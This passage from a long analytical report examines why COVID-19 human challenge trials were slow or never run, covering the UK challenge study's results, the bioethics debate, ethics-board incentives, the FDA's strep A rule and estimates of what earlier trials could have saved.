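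The criteria weigh risk against benefit, so the case for a trial could weaken even if the trial became no more dangerous, as happened over the rest of 2020.

### How ordinary trials overtook the idea

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme that eventually spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines. It chose a few promising candidates and paid for factories to start making them before anyone knew whether they worked. Advocates had hoped that challenge trials would guide both decisions, but the government had enough money, and was in enough of a hurry, to proceed without that evidence.

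Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling people in their Phase 3 trials on 27 July. Six days earlier, executives from both companies had told a congressional committee that they did not intend to run challenge trials. Some people still worried that lockdowns would suppress the virus and leave the trials with too few cases, but infections rose sharply in the autumn. Both companies announced in November that their vaccines were more than 90% effective, and the FDA authorised them in December. British regulators authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December.

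Rosenheck thinks the three companies' decision was sound in hindsight, though she notes it could have turned out badly. Nobody had expected such effective vaccines, and if the first ones had failed, a challenge trial might have helped test the next candidates.

### Johnson & Johnson and Leiden

Johnson & Johnson was further behind, having not settled on a vaccine until March or begun its first human trials until late July. It therefore worried more than its competitors that by the time it reached Phase 3, too little virus would be circulating or too few people would be willing to join. At the congressional hearing, Macaya Douoguih of Janssen, its Belgian subsidiary, said only that the company had not yet decided about challenge trials.

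Janssen was paying for the preparation of a challenge strain. By August it was working with Leiden University Medical Center to produce the virus to the standard required for drugs, and the partners also developed a protocol. They still needed regulatory approval and a study to find the dose.

Johnson & Johnson began its ordinary Phase 3 trial on 23 September, and by 17 December it had enrolled 45,000 people without serious delay. It had good results about six weeks later, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. The challenge trial was still not ready, and the company did not pursue it because it could no longer speed up authorisation. Leiden's scientists could have used the strain to study the disease, but the company had paid for it in order to get a vaccine to market.

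Johnson & Johnson is therefore a poor example of a company forgoing a trial that would have benefited it. It was prepared to infect volunteers if necessary, but by the time it could have, it had nothing to gain. Ethical caution may have contributed to the late start, but Rosenheck says the company stopped because the ordinary trial moved so quickly. She also says the partners could probably have produced the virus faster.

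### The US National Institutes of Health

In early March 2020, Memoli suggested preparing for a challenge trial. The idea surprised Anthony Fauci, director of the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, and his staff. By May the NIH's leaders were publicly sceptical. Christine Grady, head of bioethics at its research hospital, would not rule out a challenge trial but did not want it to divert effort from other ways of testing vaccines. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, doubted that it would save much time and mentioned "multiple ethical issues".

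The NIH prepared for a challenge trial as a precaution. Fauci said in June 2020 that the agency was making doses of the virus and hoped not to use them. In July he asked Memoli to assemble a team and write a protocol, and in August he announced a contract with a laboratory at Colorado State University to manufacture the strain. He called the trial a "Plan C or D", to be used only if the virus became too rare for ordinary trials. Memoli wrote the protocol, but the laboratory did not have the virus ready until after the FDA had authorised the first vaccines, and the NIH never ran the trial. According to Rosenheck, who interviewed Memoli, the agency never really intended to.

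Officials objected that a challenge trial would take too long to set up and be too risky for volunteers, especially as there was no reliable treatment for anyone who became seriously ill. They also expected ordinary trials to be quick and to provide better data, since results from the healthy young adults in a challenge trial might not apply to everyone else.

It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Concern about the danger to volunteers counts as resistance, whereas the doubts about speed and usefulness would have applied even to a perfectly safe trial. By November the practical reasons were enough on their own. In the spring, when nobody yet knew how the ordinary trials would go, ethical worries may have mattered more. Rosenheck says that no outsider knows what Fauci and Collins were thinking.

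The NIH's reluctance also affected others, because it was probably the only American institution with the staff, facilities and money for a challenge trial, and its support might have drawn in companies, universities and charities, as happened in Britain. The NIH considered a trial only as a way to speed up the approval of the leading vaccines. A trial could instead have tested smaller doses, to stretch the supply, or vaccines that were cheaper and easier to transport. Rosenheck thinks these benefits were too uncertain to oblige any institution to run a trial.

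### The British programme

In May 2020 Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had just become chair of the British government's Vaccine Taskforce, asked Rapeport to form a group to explore challenge trials. The group came to include Imperial and three other universities, the Royal Free Hospital in London, and hVIVO, a company that runs challenge trials for clients. hVIVO and the Imperial researchers worked through the spring and summer with no guarantee of government support or ethical approval.

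The British researchers also used this time to estimate how dangerous the trial would be. Early data from China suggested that about 0.03% of infected young people died and 1% needed hospital treatment. At those rates, infecting 100 volunteers would carry a 3% chance of at least one death, and on average one volunteer would need hospital treatment. The researchers considered this too dangerous, but they expected the estimate to change as they got better data and chose volunteers more carefully.

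By the autumn they could use QCOVID, a risk calculator that Oxford researchers had built from British health records. The Imperial team accepted only people whose estimated risk was no higher than that of a 30-year-old with no risk factors, which the calculator put at one in 250,000 for death and one in 4,902 for hospital treatment. Comparing these figures with the much higher Chinese ones is misleading, because QCOVID was based on the whole population, most of whom had not caught the virus. Its estimates therefore include the chance of escaping infection, which was much smaller for volunteers who had the virus dripped into their noses. The team also used the calculator when explaining the risks to volunteers.

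On 20 October the British government announced £33.6 million for producing the virus, reserving facilities and running a study to find the dose. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, said the work would improve understanding of the virus and speed up the most promising vaccines. Pfizer announced its results less than three weeks later, so challenge trials were no longer needed to speed up the first vaccines. The British continued because they had always thought a challenge trial would be useful for other purposes, including basic research and testing later vaccines.

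The Health Research Authority, which oversees medical research in Britain, had a specially formed ethics committee review the plans. The committee approved the study in February 2021, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March, about ten months after Bingham's request. One of these volunteers, Alastair Fraser-Urquhart, later co-wrote the 1Day Sooner paper criticising American rules on challenge agents.

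### What the British study found

The study enrolled 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 who were unvaccinated and not known to have had COVID-19. Researchers screened their hearts, lungs and blood, then put drops containing an early strain of the virus into their noses. The dose was ten times the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it, the smallest the laboratory could reliably measure. Volunteers then spent at least 14 days alone in hospital rooms designed to keep the virus from escaping. Doctors planned to give six of the first volunteers the antiviral remdesivir before they could become seriously ill, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*.

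The study's purpose was to find a dose of the virus that was safe and infected enough people to be usable in later trials. It did not test a vaccine, and it had no placebo group because everyone received the virus.

Killingley and colleagues released the results on 1 February 2022, and Nature Medicine published them at the end of March. The researchers left two volunteers out of the main analysis. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* explains that blood tests showed both had developed antibodies between screening and exposure. Eighteen of the other 34 volunteers (53%) became infected. Sixteen of them had mild to moderate symptoms, mostly in the nose and throat, and two had none. Virus levels peaked about five days after exposure, and some people without symptoms carried as much virus as those who felt ill.

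There were no serious adverse events. The most troublesome symptom was a partial or complete loss of smell, which affected 15 of the infected volunteers. Six months later it had gone or greatly improved, according to Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, a conference report that includes a talk by the study's leader, Christopher Chiu. The researchers followed the volunteers for a year and repeatedly tested their memory and reasoning. The infected volunteers scored slightly lower than the uninfected ones, but none reported lasting problems with memory or reasoning.

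These results are reassuring, but the study was too small to show that infection was safe. Even with no serious complications among 18 infected people, the true risk could be as high as about 15%. The case for the trial's safety therefore rested mainly on what doctors already knew about young adults who had caught COVID-19 naturally.

An infection rate of 53% was high enough to test a vaccine on about 100 volunteers. But the study's last volunteers did not start until July 2021, seven months after the FDA authorised the first vaccines.

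The study's daily samples also showed that rapid home tests were good at identifying people carrying live virus, a finding that Kalimuddin and colleagues say influenced British policy on how often to test. The study also let researchers examine people who had fought off the virus after exposure, who in ordinary life rarely know they have been exposed. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (Wagstaffe, Ascough and Openshaw, 2025) reports that some volunteers briefly had traces of the virus, without symptoms or antibodies, and showed a very early immune response in the nose. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* tracked this response cell by cell in 16 of the volunteers, only six of whom developed a sustained infection.

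### Reinfection and new variants

By the time researchers had a working method of infecting volunteers, it was becoming difficult to find people who could be infected. In May 2021 a team at Oxford began a second study, this time of people aged 18 to 30 who had already had COVID-19. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* that they exposed 36 volunteers to the strain used in the first study, hoping to find a dose that would infect half of them.

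The team started with the original dose and gave each new group ten times as much virus as the last, until the final group received 10,000 times the original dose. Nobody developed a sustained infection. Five people had brief traces of the virus, and these five had started with fewer antibodies than the others. There were no serious adverse events, and most volunteers had only mild complaints such as tiredness or a stuffy nose. As the national vaccination programme advanced, the team could no longer find enough unvaccinated people, and seven of the eight volunteers in the last group had already received three doses of vaccine.

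The volunteers' immunity protected them much less against newer variants. After leaving quarantine, 14 of the 36 caught the Omicron variant in ordinary life. The study gave good evidence that past infection and vaccination protect against the original strain, but it also showed that this strain no longer infected enough people to be useful for testing vaccines. More than 99% of people in Britain had antibodies by then, so researchers needed a variant that could get past them.

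Wagstaffe and colleagues describe plans to use the Delta and Omicron variants in challenge trials of people with existing immunity. Singapore's first challenge trial of any kind used Delta and was still running in June 2025. Earlier attempts to run one there had failed partly because the country lacked suitable quarantine rooms and experience with the method. By the time of the Delta study, most Singaporeans had already had COVID-19. Kalimuddin and colleagues report that this made volunteers more willing to take part because they thought their own risk was low.

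Planning for challenge trials of vaccines resumed in March 2024 with the launch of MUSICC, a consortium led by Imperial College London. It aims to develop vaccines that act in the nose and airways to stop people from catching and spreading the virus, which existing vaccines do poorly. Imperial's *Global human challenge consortium to push for next generation of vaccines* describes the planned trials of these vaccines. The sites would be in Britain, the rest of Europe, the United States and Singapore, according to *Global consortium plans coordinated human challenge studies*, an announcement from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), one of the project's funders.

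In August 2026, MUSICC was recruiting for a study that was still groundwork for vaccine challenge trials. Volunteers had to be healthy, aged 18 to 50 and vaccinated against COVID-19. The researchers intended to expose them to an Omicron subvariant and find a dose that would infect 50–70% of them with few or no symptoms. According to Imperial College London's *A new human challenge study for COVID-19*, the researchers expected only about a fifth of applicants to have antibody levels low enough to qualify. At that rate, they would have to test the blood of about 500 people to find 100 for a vaccine trial, and more if they excluded anyone for other reasons. No team appears to have completed a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine by late 2026.

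## The ethical dispute and the incentives of those who decided

In March 2021, the month Imperial infected its first volunteers, the online magazine Cato Unbound published a debate among three bioethicists on whether anyone should run COVID-19 challenge trials. Jessica Flanigan of the University of Richmond argued for the trials, while Charles Weijer of Western University in Canada and Ben Bramble of the Australian National University argued against them. Together they covered most of the objections officials had raised over the previous year.

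### The case for the trials

In *The Case for Challenge Trials*, Flanigan first argues that while a disease is spreading exponentially, each day of delay leads to more deaths than the day before. She thinks officials are too cautious because they overlook an "invisible graveyard" of people whom an earlier vaccine would have saved. Challenge trials could still help after the first vaccines arrived, for instance by showing whether one dose was enough or how small a dose would work.

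Her other main argument is about consent. Adults may climb mountains, donate an organ or take dangerous jobs, and in 2020 societies relied on health workers to risk infection. Flanigan sees no good reason to stop healthy adults who understand the danger from taking the same kind of risk for the same purpose. She would also let researchers pay them, as governments pay soldiers and firefighters. An ethics board may know more about the medical risk, but it does not know how much the volunteer cares about helping, or how likely they are to catch the virus anyway.

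Organ donation is the most useful of these comparisons because a doctor takes part in the harm. A surgeon who removes a kidney from a healthy donor injures someone who gets no medical benefit, and doctors accept this to help a single patient, while a challenge trial might help millions. But the comparison supports a trial only if the risk to volunteers is about as small and as well understood as the risk to donors. In early 2020, the risk to volunteers was not well understood.

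Flanigan also cites an argument by Nir Eyal, the philosopher who co-wrote the March 2020 proposal, that volunteers might be safer inside the trial than outside it. They would be more likely to catch the virus, but excellent care would make them less likely to die of it. This can be true only for people who already face a high risk of infection. If the care halved the chance that an infection would kill, the trial would be safer only for people who were more than 50% likely to catch the virus anyway. Few young people could have been sure of that in 2020.

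### Objections and replies

In *SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Studies Should Not Be Permitted*, Weijer accepts challenge trials in general but objects that COVID-19 trials would abandon the safeguards that made earlier ones acceptable. In malaria trials, for example, researchers use a strain that the drug chloroquine reliably kills. COVID-19 could cause strokes, heart damage or death even in young adults, and doctors had no cure. The British team planned to use remdesivir, but a large international trial had concluded that it did not prevent deaths.

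Advocates could reply that choosing volunteers carefully would protect them even without a cure. This argument became more convincing during 2020, as doctors learned who was most at risk and got better at treating severe cases. It was a weaker answer to the worry about lasting harm. Rosenheck points out that the known risk of death fell over the year, while the known risk of long-term illness rose as doctors learned about long COVID. Advocates could say only that adults may consent to a partly unknown risk, as healthy volunteers do in the first trials of new drugs.

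Weijer also argues that challenge trials could not have saved any lives, because they would have come too late. Two recent influenza challenge models had taken 15 and 19 months to develop, and each step in finding the right dose takes about a month. Researchers would have to start again for each new variant, and by the time they finished, ordinary methods would have produced an updated vaccine. Flanigan replies that researchers could avoid some of this delay. WHO's guidance recommended looking for a dose that would make about 70% of volunteers mildly ill, but researchers could settle for a lower dose, use monkeys to find the right one, or expose volunteers to infected people instead of preparing a virus.

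She gives no timetable for these shortcuts, and the British experience mostly supports Weijer. The British needed about ten months just to infect their first volunteer. However, they could have moved faster, since they worked for the first five months without guaranteed funding.

Weijer objects that a trial in a hundred healthy people in their twenties reveals little about rare side effects and nothing about how a vaccine works in the elderly. Flanigan answers that ordinary trials also use carefully selected people. Weijer rightly calls this a false equivalence, since an ordinary trial includes tens of thousands of people of many ages. A better reply is that Eyal and his co-authors had proposed a separate safety study, which would have measured immune responses in older people too. Those responses would still be indirect evidence of protection, but much better than no evidence.

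The damage a volunteer's death might do to public trust is harder to assess. Rosenheck thinks it may have been the most important risk, because a loss of confidence in vaccines could harm far more people than the trial itself. Flanigan says critics offer little evidence for this, and cites an international survey in which most people thought challenge trials were probably or definitely ethical. But people can approve of a trial in a survey and still be angry when somebody dies. Walter Reed's volunteers had given written consent, and their deaths still caused an outcry.

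Weijer argues from principle that researchers owe volunteers the same duty of care that doctors owe patients. He imagines a woman who wants to give her heart to a brilliant COVID-19 researcher, knowing that she will die. Her choice is free and might save many lives, but he thinks her doctors must refuse because of their duty towards her. Flanigan denies that doctors must put a patient's medical interests above the patient's own values. She would let individual doctors refuse to take part, but not let them stop others who are willing.

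The heart example shows at most that consent does not justify every risk. The donor is certain to die, whereas a young volunteer would almost certainly have survived. Weijer accepts malaria trials, in which doctors knowingly make healthy people ill, so the duty of care, as he understands it, must allow some harm. He and Flanigan therefore disagree mainly about how much risk to allow and who should decide. A reader who believed the early Chinese figures for the risk of death could reasonably side with Weijer. The case for the trials was considerably stronger by the autumn, when the estimated risk was lower.

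Bramble's objection, in *Challenge Trials Are a Poor Substitute for an Effective Pandemic Response*, is more unusual. He argues that a society becomes more selfish, and will prepare less well for the next crisis, if it lets a few noble people risk their lives because everyone else will not wear masks. Flanigan blames more than half a million American deaths largely on incompetence and excessive caution, but Bramble blames the government because, unlike Australia and New Zealand, it failed to provide protective equipment, testing and contact tracing or to impose strict lockdowns. He would accept a challenge trial in a country that had suppressed the virus so well that ordinary trials were impossible.

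Bramble is right that Flanigan exaggerates. Even by the optimistic estimate in the March 2020 proposal, challenge trials would have saved only several months, and many of those people died before any vaccine could have reached them. But Bramble's own argument depends on a claim about psychology for which he gives no evidence. Flanigan also points out that ordinary vaccine trials expose some people to risk for the benefit of others, and Bramble does not object to those. He replies that ordinary trials are necessary and challenge trials are not, but this assumes the time saved would have been worth little.

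### Asymmetric blame

None of these arguments was strong enough to settle the matter, so the incentives of the people deciding may have mattered. AI Impacts attributes the slow use of challenge trials to a conflict between companies and the bodies that review them. COVID-19 vaccines brought Pfizer and Moderna tens of billions of dollars each, at profit margins of 25% to 60%, so both companies had reason to want faster trials. But they needed approval from ethics boards and regulators, who would get none of that money.

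Most American ethics boards belong to the university or hospital where the research takes place. Others are independent companies that charge researchers for reviews. The FDA and another federal agency, the Office for Human Research Protections, audit the boards, which encourages them to document everything. According to AI Impacts, researchers cannot appeal a board's decision. Federal regulations do require a board that rejects a study to give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond, so AI Impacts goes too far when it says that boards do not have to justify their decisions.

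If a study leads to a discovery, the researchers and their institution gain prestige, but the board that approved it rarely does. If the study becomes a scandal, people blame the board. This report uses the term asymmetric blame for an incentive like this, where a decision-maker is punished for approving something harmful but not for blocking something good. AI Impacts takes the idea from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls it asymmetric justice.

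| | If the study would have gone well | If the study would have gone badly |
|---|---|---|
| Board approves | Researchers get the credit | Board gets the blame |
| Board refuses | Patients lose a treatment, but few people notice | Nobody learns that the board was right |

Suppose a trial has a 3% chance of killing one volunteer and would bring forward a vaccine that saves 1,000 lives. The expected loss is 0.03 lives, so the expected benefit is more than 30,000 times as large. A board member who expects blame for a death and no credit for the lives saved would weigh only the 3% risk, and could refuse the trial without being foolish or unkind.

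But asymmetric blame cannot be the only incentive, because boards would then refuse almost everything, and they have approved hundreds of challenge trials. Members of a local board work alongside the researchers whose plans they review, and an independent board needs customers. Many members presumably also want medicine to advance. The theory therefore predicts only that boards will be too cautious on average, especially about unusual and frightening proposals, not how much too cautious.

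AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to the FDA, which it describes as insulated from the pressure to approve vaccines quickly. Insulation can also be useful, because an agency that gave way to every demand for speed might sometimes approve vaccines that did not work. In the autumn of 2020, for example, the FDA and Pfizer resisted political pressure to get a vaccine approved before the American presidential election.

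### Who held back first

COVID-19 should have been a good test of this theory, because the trials were unusual and frightening. Yet there is no sign that any ethics board refused one. A specially formed British committee considered the risks, benefits and payments, and whether volunteers would understand what they were agreeing to, according to the Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 human challenge studies*. After questioning the researchers and receiving more information, the committee approved the study on 16 February 2021, less than four months after the government announced its funding. Another committee approved a further study at Imperial on 7 July 2026, according to Imperial College London's *ethical and safety considerations*.

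Elsewhere, the sponsors and funders held back first. Pfizer and Moderna never planned a challenge trial, Johnson & Johnson dropped its plan after its ordinary trial succeeded, and the NIH treated its own challenge trial as a distant backup.

Sponsors may have held back because they expected a refusal, which would still count under AI Impacts' definition. The evidence for this is thin. Anthony Fauci often said that a challenge trial would have to pass rigorous ethical and regulatory review, but he gave other reasons for preferring ordinary trials. Johnson & Johnson paid for a strain, which it would have been very unlikely to do if it had been sure that an ethics board would refuse. Companies did have reason to wonder whether regulators would license a vaccine on data from a few young volunteers. If regulators would not, a challenge trial would have earned a company little, even if an ethics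 board had approved it.

Asymmetric blame is a better explanation for some of the sponsors than for the boards. Rosenheck suggests that the public might see a volunteer's death as a heroic sacrifice, but less readily if a company stood to profit. Johnson & Johnson was already facing blame for its part in the American opioid crisis. The NIH would not have profited from an earlier vaccine, and it risked losing the public's trust. Rosenheck thinks its duty to the public may have required it to take fewer risks than a company would.

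The British government faced much the same incentives and still paid for a trial. Its officials would have had to answer for a death and could not sell the vaccine. Rosenheck attributes the difference partly to the wider uses that British researchers saw for challenge trials. Fear of blame may have made American officials more cautious, but it cannot explain why the two governments decided differently.

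AI Impacts is therefore probably right about the incentives of ethics boards, but the COVID-19 record does not show that boards were the obstacle. The sponsors' practical doubts explain more of what happened, and many of those doubts proved correct. Past caution may still have contributed indirectly, because more centres might have been ready to start a challenge trial if researchers had run them more freely before 2020. Nobody has measured this effect.

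### What review costs and what it prevents

Delays and paperwork are the most visible burdens of ethics review. Grace found that data-protection rules and ethics review together accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of a harmless survey she ran. This is her impression of a single project, and she says she may have misunderstood the rules. Part of the burden also came from European privacy law. The British COVID-19 review was quick by ordinary standards, but even a few months matter when thousands of people are dying each day.

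A full estimate would also have to include studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal or were put off by the paperwork. Review boards have no record of these studies. But the estimate would also have to include the abuses that review has prevented, which are just as hard to count.

Good evidence shows that such abuses happened when review was weak or absent. The scandals that led to the 1974 Act included Willowbrook, Tuskegee, and a case at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York, where doctors injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. No deaths appear in the published record of challenge trials since 1980. Review boards have kept researchers to mild or treatable diseases, which probably explains some of the improvement. Better medicine and changing attitudes also helped, so we can't tell from this comparison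 how much of the improvement is due to the boards.

Flanigan argues that these scandals are not a reason to forbid challenge trials, since researchers can follow existing ethical standards. In the worst cases the victims had not given proper consent, so a strict consent rule would have been enough to prevent those abuses. But someone independent has to check that volunteers understand the risks and that researchers have not understated them. This is a strong reason to have ethics boards, though a weaker one for letting them turn away well-informed adults who accept a study's risks.

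### The strep A restriction

If Grace is right that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, the ban was a much clearer refusal. The bacterium usually causes sore throats, but it can also invade the body or set off rheumatic fever, an immune reaction that can permanently damage the heart. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimate of 639,000 deaths a year, which is higher than Grace's figure.

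The ban she describes goes back to a small study in Boston. Between 1965 and 1967, researchers gave 21 healthy children weekly injections of a crude strep A vaccine for 18 to 33 weeks. Each child had a sibling with a history of rheumatic fever. Two of the children developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. The researchers had no control group, so they compared the children with an earlier group of patients' siblings. Among the vaccinated children, 3 of 18 strep throat infections led to rheumatic fever, compared with 5 of 447 in the earlier group.

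This was alarming, but it did not prove that the vaccine was to blame. All three children had caught strep A before they fell ill, according to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a World Health Organization roadmap. One of them had a strain associated with rheumatic fever. Asturias and colleagues add that the 85 other healthy siblings from whom the researchers had chosen the 21 would have made a better comparison, but the researchers gave no figures for them.

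Later studies were more encouraging, showing that a strep A vaccine could work. In challenge trials in the 1970s, researchers vaccinated volunteers with a purified strep A protein and then deliberately infected them. Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues (2023) report in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* that the vaccine was up to 89% effective, with no serious adverse events.

The FDA's January 1979 regulation had a much narrower purpose than Grace suggests, according to the agency's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005). An expert panel had been reviewing old products already on sale, including mixtures of killed bacteria that manufacturers recommended for colds, asthma and arthritis. There was no standard for measuring their strength, and the manufacturers had no clinical data showing they were safe or effective. The panel decided that strep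 A in such products was an unacceptable risk, but said it was not condemning purified strep A vaccines, which researchers were then testing in people.

The regulation did not make this distinction clear. Walkinshaw and colleagues quote it as prohibiting "Group A streptococcus organisms or their derivatives" in vaccines. Vaccine developers took it to cover new vaccines as well, and some scientists still describe it that way. *Differing Efficacies of Lead Group A Streptococcal Vaccine Candidates* and *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*, which both report animal experiments, call it a ban that applied to human research.

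The FDA's regulation was not a complete ban. *Safety and Immunogenicity of a Recombinant Multivalent Group A Streptococcal Vaccine* describes a trial in Baltimore in which researchers gave a new strep A vaccine to 28 healthy adults between October 1999 and February 2003, while the regulation was still in force. Asturias and colleagues list the FDA as the trial's regulator. They also count the trial among those held since the FDA lifted its ban, although it ended more than two years before the agency decided to remove the regulation.

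Even so, the practical effect was close to what Grace describes. The trial's lead researcher, Karen Kotloff, said in Reuters Health's *Recombinant Multivalent Group A Strep Vaccine Shows Promise In Phase I Trial* that about 30 years had passed since a strep vaccine last entered a clinical trial. Developers complained about the regulation at a government workshop in March 2004. The following year the FDA announced that it would remove the rule, calling it obsolete and "a perceived impediment" to new vaccines. The agency expected no serious objections, and the removal took effect in June 2006.

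Asymmetric blame explains this delay quite well. The FDA had a clear reason to act against products that might damage children's hearts, but little reason to check whether the wording of its regulation was discouraging better ones. The field could come to a halt without any regulator refusing a vaccine trial, because developers could see the regulation and the Boston study and invest elsewhere.

The number of deaths the regulation caused is much harder to estimate. An American rule could not forbid trials in other countries, but none took place there either, which suggests that fear of rheumatic fever and other obstacles also mattered. Strep A has more than 200 variants of the protein that most of the vaccines target, and researchers still have not found a measurable immune response that reliably predicts protection. Walkinshaw and colleagues also mention commercial barriers. By 2023, 17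 years after the regulation ended, no modern strep A vaccine had reached a Phase 3 trial. An earlier start might have prevented some of the deaths Grace mentions, but it would be wrong to attribute all or even most of them to the FDA.

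## What earlier challenge trials could have saved

The claim that faster challenge trials could have saved trillions of dollars comes from a short calculation by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts. He multiplies his estimate of how much sooner a vaccine would have arrived by what each month of the pandemic cost. His monthly costs are rough but usable, while his estimate of the time saved is much more doubtful.

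### The calculation

AI Impacts assumes that a challenge trial and a larger safety trial would have replaced Phase 3, and that researchers would have finished preparing by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their Phase 3 trials. A challenge trial takes two months and the Phase 3 trials took four, so the vaccines would have arrived two months sooner.

Heninger also considers a bolder plan, which he calls very speculative. In March 2020 researchers could have vaccinated volunteers and then put them in contact with people sick with COVID-19. They would not have needed to manufacture the virus or find the right dose. They would have known which vaccines worked by May, six months earlier than they did. The volunteers would have faced considerably more risk. Heninger adds that he found no detailed plan for such a trial, that factories might not have been ready, and that people might have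 trusted a rushed vaccine less.

He values the time using an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that by April 2022 the pandemic had cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there. He spreads these losses evenly over 25 months, so two months account for 8% of them, or $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths. Six months account for three times as much.

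His second method compares American deaths before and after vaccines became common. About 540,000 people died of COVID-19 in the year to 15 March 2021, and 430,000 in the following year. The difference is roughly 10,000 deaths a month, so vaccines would have prevented about 20,000 more deaths if they had come two months earlier, and 60,000 more if six months earlier.

To estimate the worldwide savings, Heninger multiplies the US dollar figure by four, because the United States has about a quarter of the world's GDP, and the number of lives saved by six, because it recorded a sixth of all confirmed deaths. He gives the result only as trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives, so the table shows the calculated figures.

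| | Two months sooner | Six months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, money | $0.8–1.8 trillion | $2.4–5.3 trillion |
| United States, deaths (first method) | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000–340,000 |
| United States, deaths (second method) | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| World, money | $3–7 trillion | $10–21 trillion |
| World, deaths (first method) | 530,000–670,000 | 1.6–2.0 million |
| World, deaths (second method) | 120,000 | 360,000 |

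The two methods differ by a factor of about five because they simplify in opposite directions. The first assumes that an earlier vaccine would have prevented every death and all the economic damage of two average months, but 430,000 Americans died in the year after vaccines became common. The second counts only the fall in deaths as the benefit of vaccines. Without vaccines, the second year would probably have been worse than the first, because new variants appeared and people took fewer precautions.

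Heninger thinks both methods give figures that are too low. The first does so, he argues, because vaccines became widely available in the United States just after the worst months. Death counts in *Vaccines at Velocity*, a 2023 modelling paper on earlier vaccination, support this. About 150,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in the last three months of 2020 and 200,000 in the next three. These counts make the first method's figure for deaths more plausible, because an earlier vaccine would not have had to prevent every death in those months to save 100,000 people.

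The global figures can be checked against Lee, Prendergast and colleagues (2021), who estimated that in January 2021 the pandemic was killing 300,000 people a month and reducing the world's GDP by about $500 billion a month. Over two months, that comes to 600,000 deaths, the middle of AI Impacts' range, but only $1 trillion in lost GDP. The dollar figures differ partly because the American total includes the cost of deaths as well as lost output.

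### Whether researchers could have been ready

Heninger takes the length of a challenge trial, and the shortest time needed to prepare one, from *Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues, 2021), which 1Day Sooner's research team drafted in May 2020. Nguyen and colleagues allow at least two weeks to isolate and screen volunteers, two weeks for the vaccine to take effect, and four weeks to observe people after infecting them, which makes two months for a one-dose vaccine. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines needed two doses, three or four weeks apart, so the trial would have taken almost three months. The saving AI Impacts estimated would then have fallen to about one month, unless researchers shortened the other steps.

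Preparation is a bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that preparing would take eight months at maximum speed: four to manufacture and test the virus and get the FDA's approval for it, and four to find the right dose. This is optimistic, because they also report that manufacturers typically need one or two months to set up production, several weeks to grow the virus and at least three or four months to test it. Isolation units for influenza trials usually have fewer than 40 beds, so a trial of 100 people would also need several sites or several rounds. The experts advising the NIH's partnership with industry thought the whole process could take one to two years, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH group weighs role of human challenge studies for SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (2020).

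To be ready by July 2020, researchers would have had to start in November 2019, two months before anyone had sequenced the virus. If they had started in March 2020, they would have finished preparing in November, when Pfizer announced its results, and their trial would have ended in January 2021, after the FDA had authorised two vaccines. In Britain, preparation took ten months, longer than these dates assume. Nguyen and colleagues had predicted that challenge trials probably wouldn't help test any vaccine already in human trials, though they might help with later ones.

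To get a result in time, researchers would have had to do without a manufactured virus. *Vaccines at Velocity* estimates that a trial that exposed volunteers to infected people could have finished by September 2020. Researchers would not have controlled the dose of virus, so some volunteers would have escaped infection and others might have received a large one. Heninger's date of May is harder to believe. The leading vaccines did not enter Phase 2, where researchers usually settle the vaccine dose, until about May. On that schedule, researchers would have been infecting people in March to test vaccines that had barely been given to anyone.

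### The two-month safety rule

Faster efficacy results might not have led to faster approval. In October 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the second dose. In *Clinical trials for accelerating pandemic vaccines*, the statistician Witold Więcek argues that this requirement for safety data, not the speed of the efficacy results, determined when vaccines were approved.

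Let *E* be the date on which the efficacy data are ready, *S* the date on which there are enough safety data, and *R* the time the regulator takes to review them. The earliest possible date of approval is then

max(*E*, *S*) + *R*.

If *S* is later than *E*, a faster efficacy trial makes no difference.

In AI Impacts' scenario, a challenge trial that began in late July would have given an efficacy result in late September, two months before Pfizer and Moderna applied for authorisation in late November. But participants in a safety trial needed three or four weeks between doses and then two months of follow-up. A safety trial that began on the same day as the challenge trial could not have satisfied the FDA before the second half of October, even if every participant had enrolled on the first day. The saving would therefore have been about one month, unless the safety trial had started earlier.

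Efficacy data may also have come more slowly than Więcek's argument suggests. In Gavi's *How deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 could help accelerate vaccine development*, Josh Morrison of 1Day Sooner complained that a trial with 30,000 people had not reached 31 infections before November. If he was right, efficacy and safety data became available at about the same time, so researchers would have had to speed up both to save much time.

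Więcek asks why the FDA wanted safety data on half of the participants, rather than a quarter or all of them, and why it said so only in October. A less demanding rule might have brought approval forward without any challenge trial. But the FDA was being cautious to protect the millions of people who would receive the vaccine, not volunteers, so any harm this caution caused should not be attributed to objections to challenge trials.

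### How many doses there were

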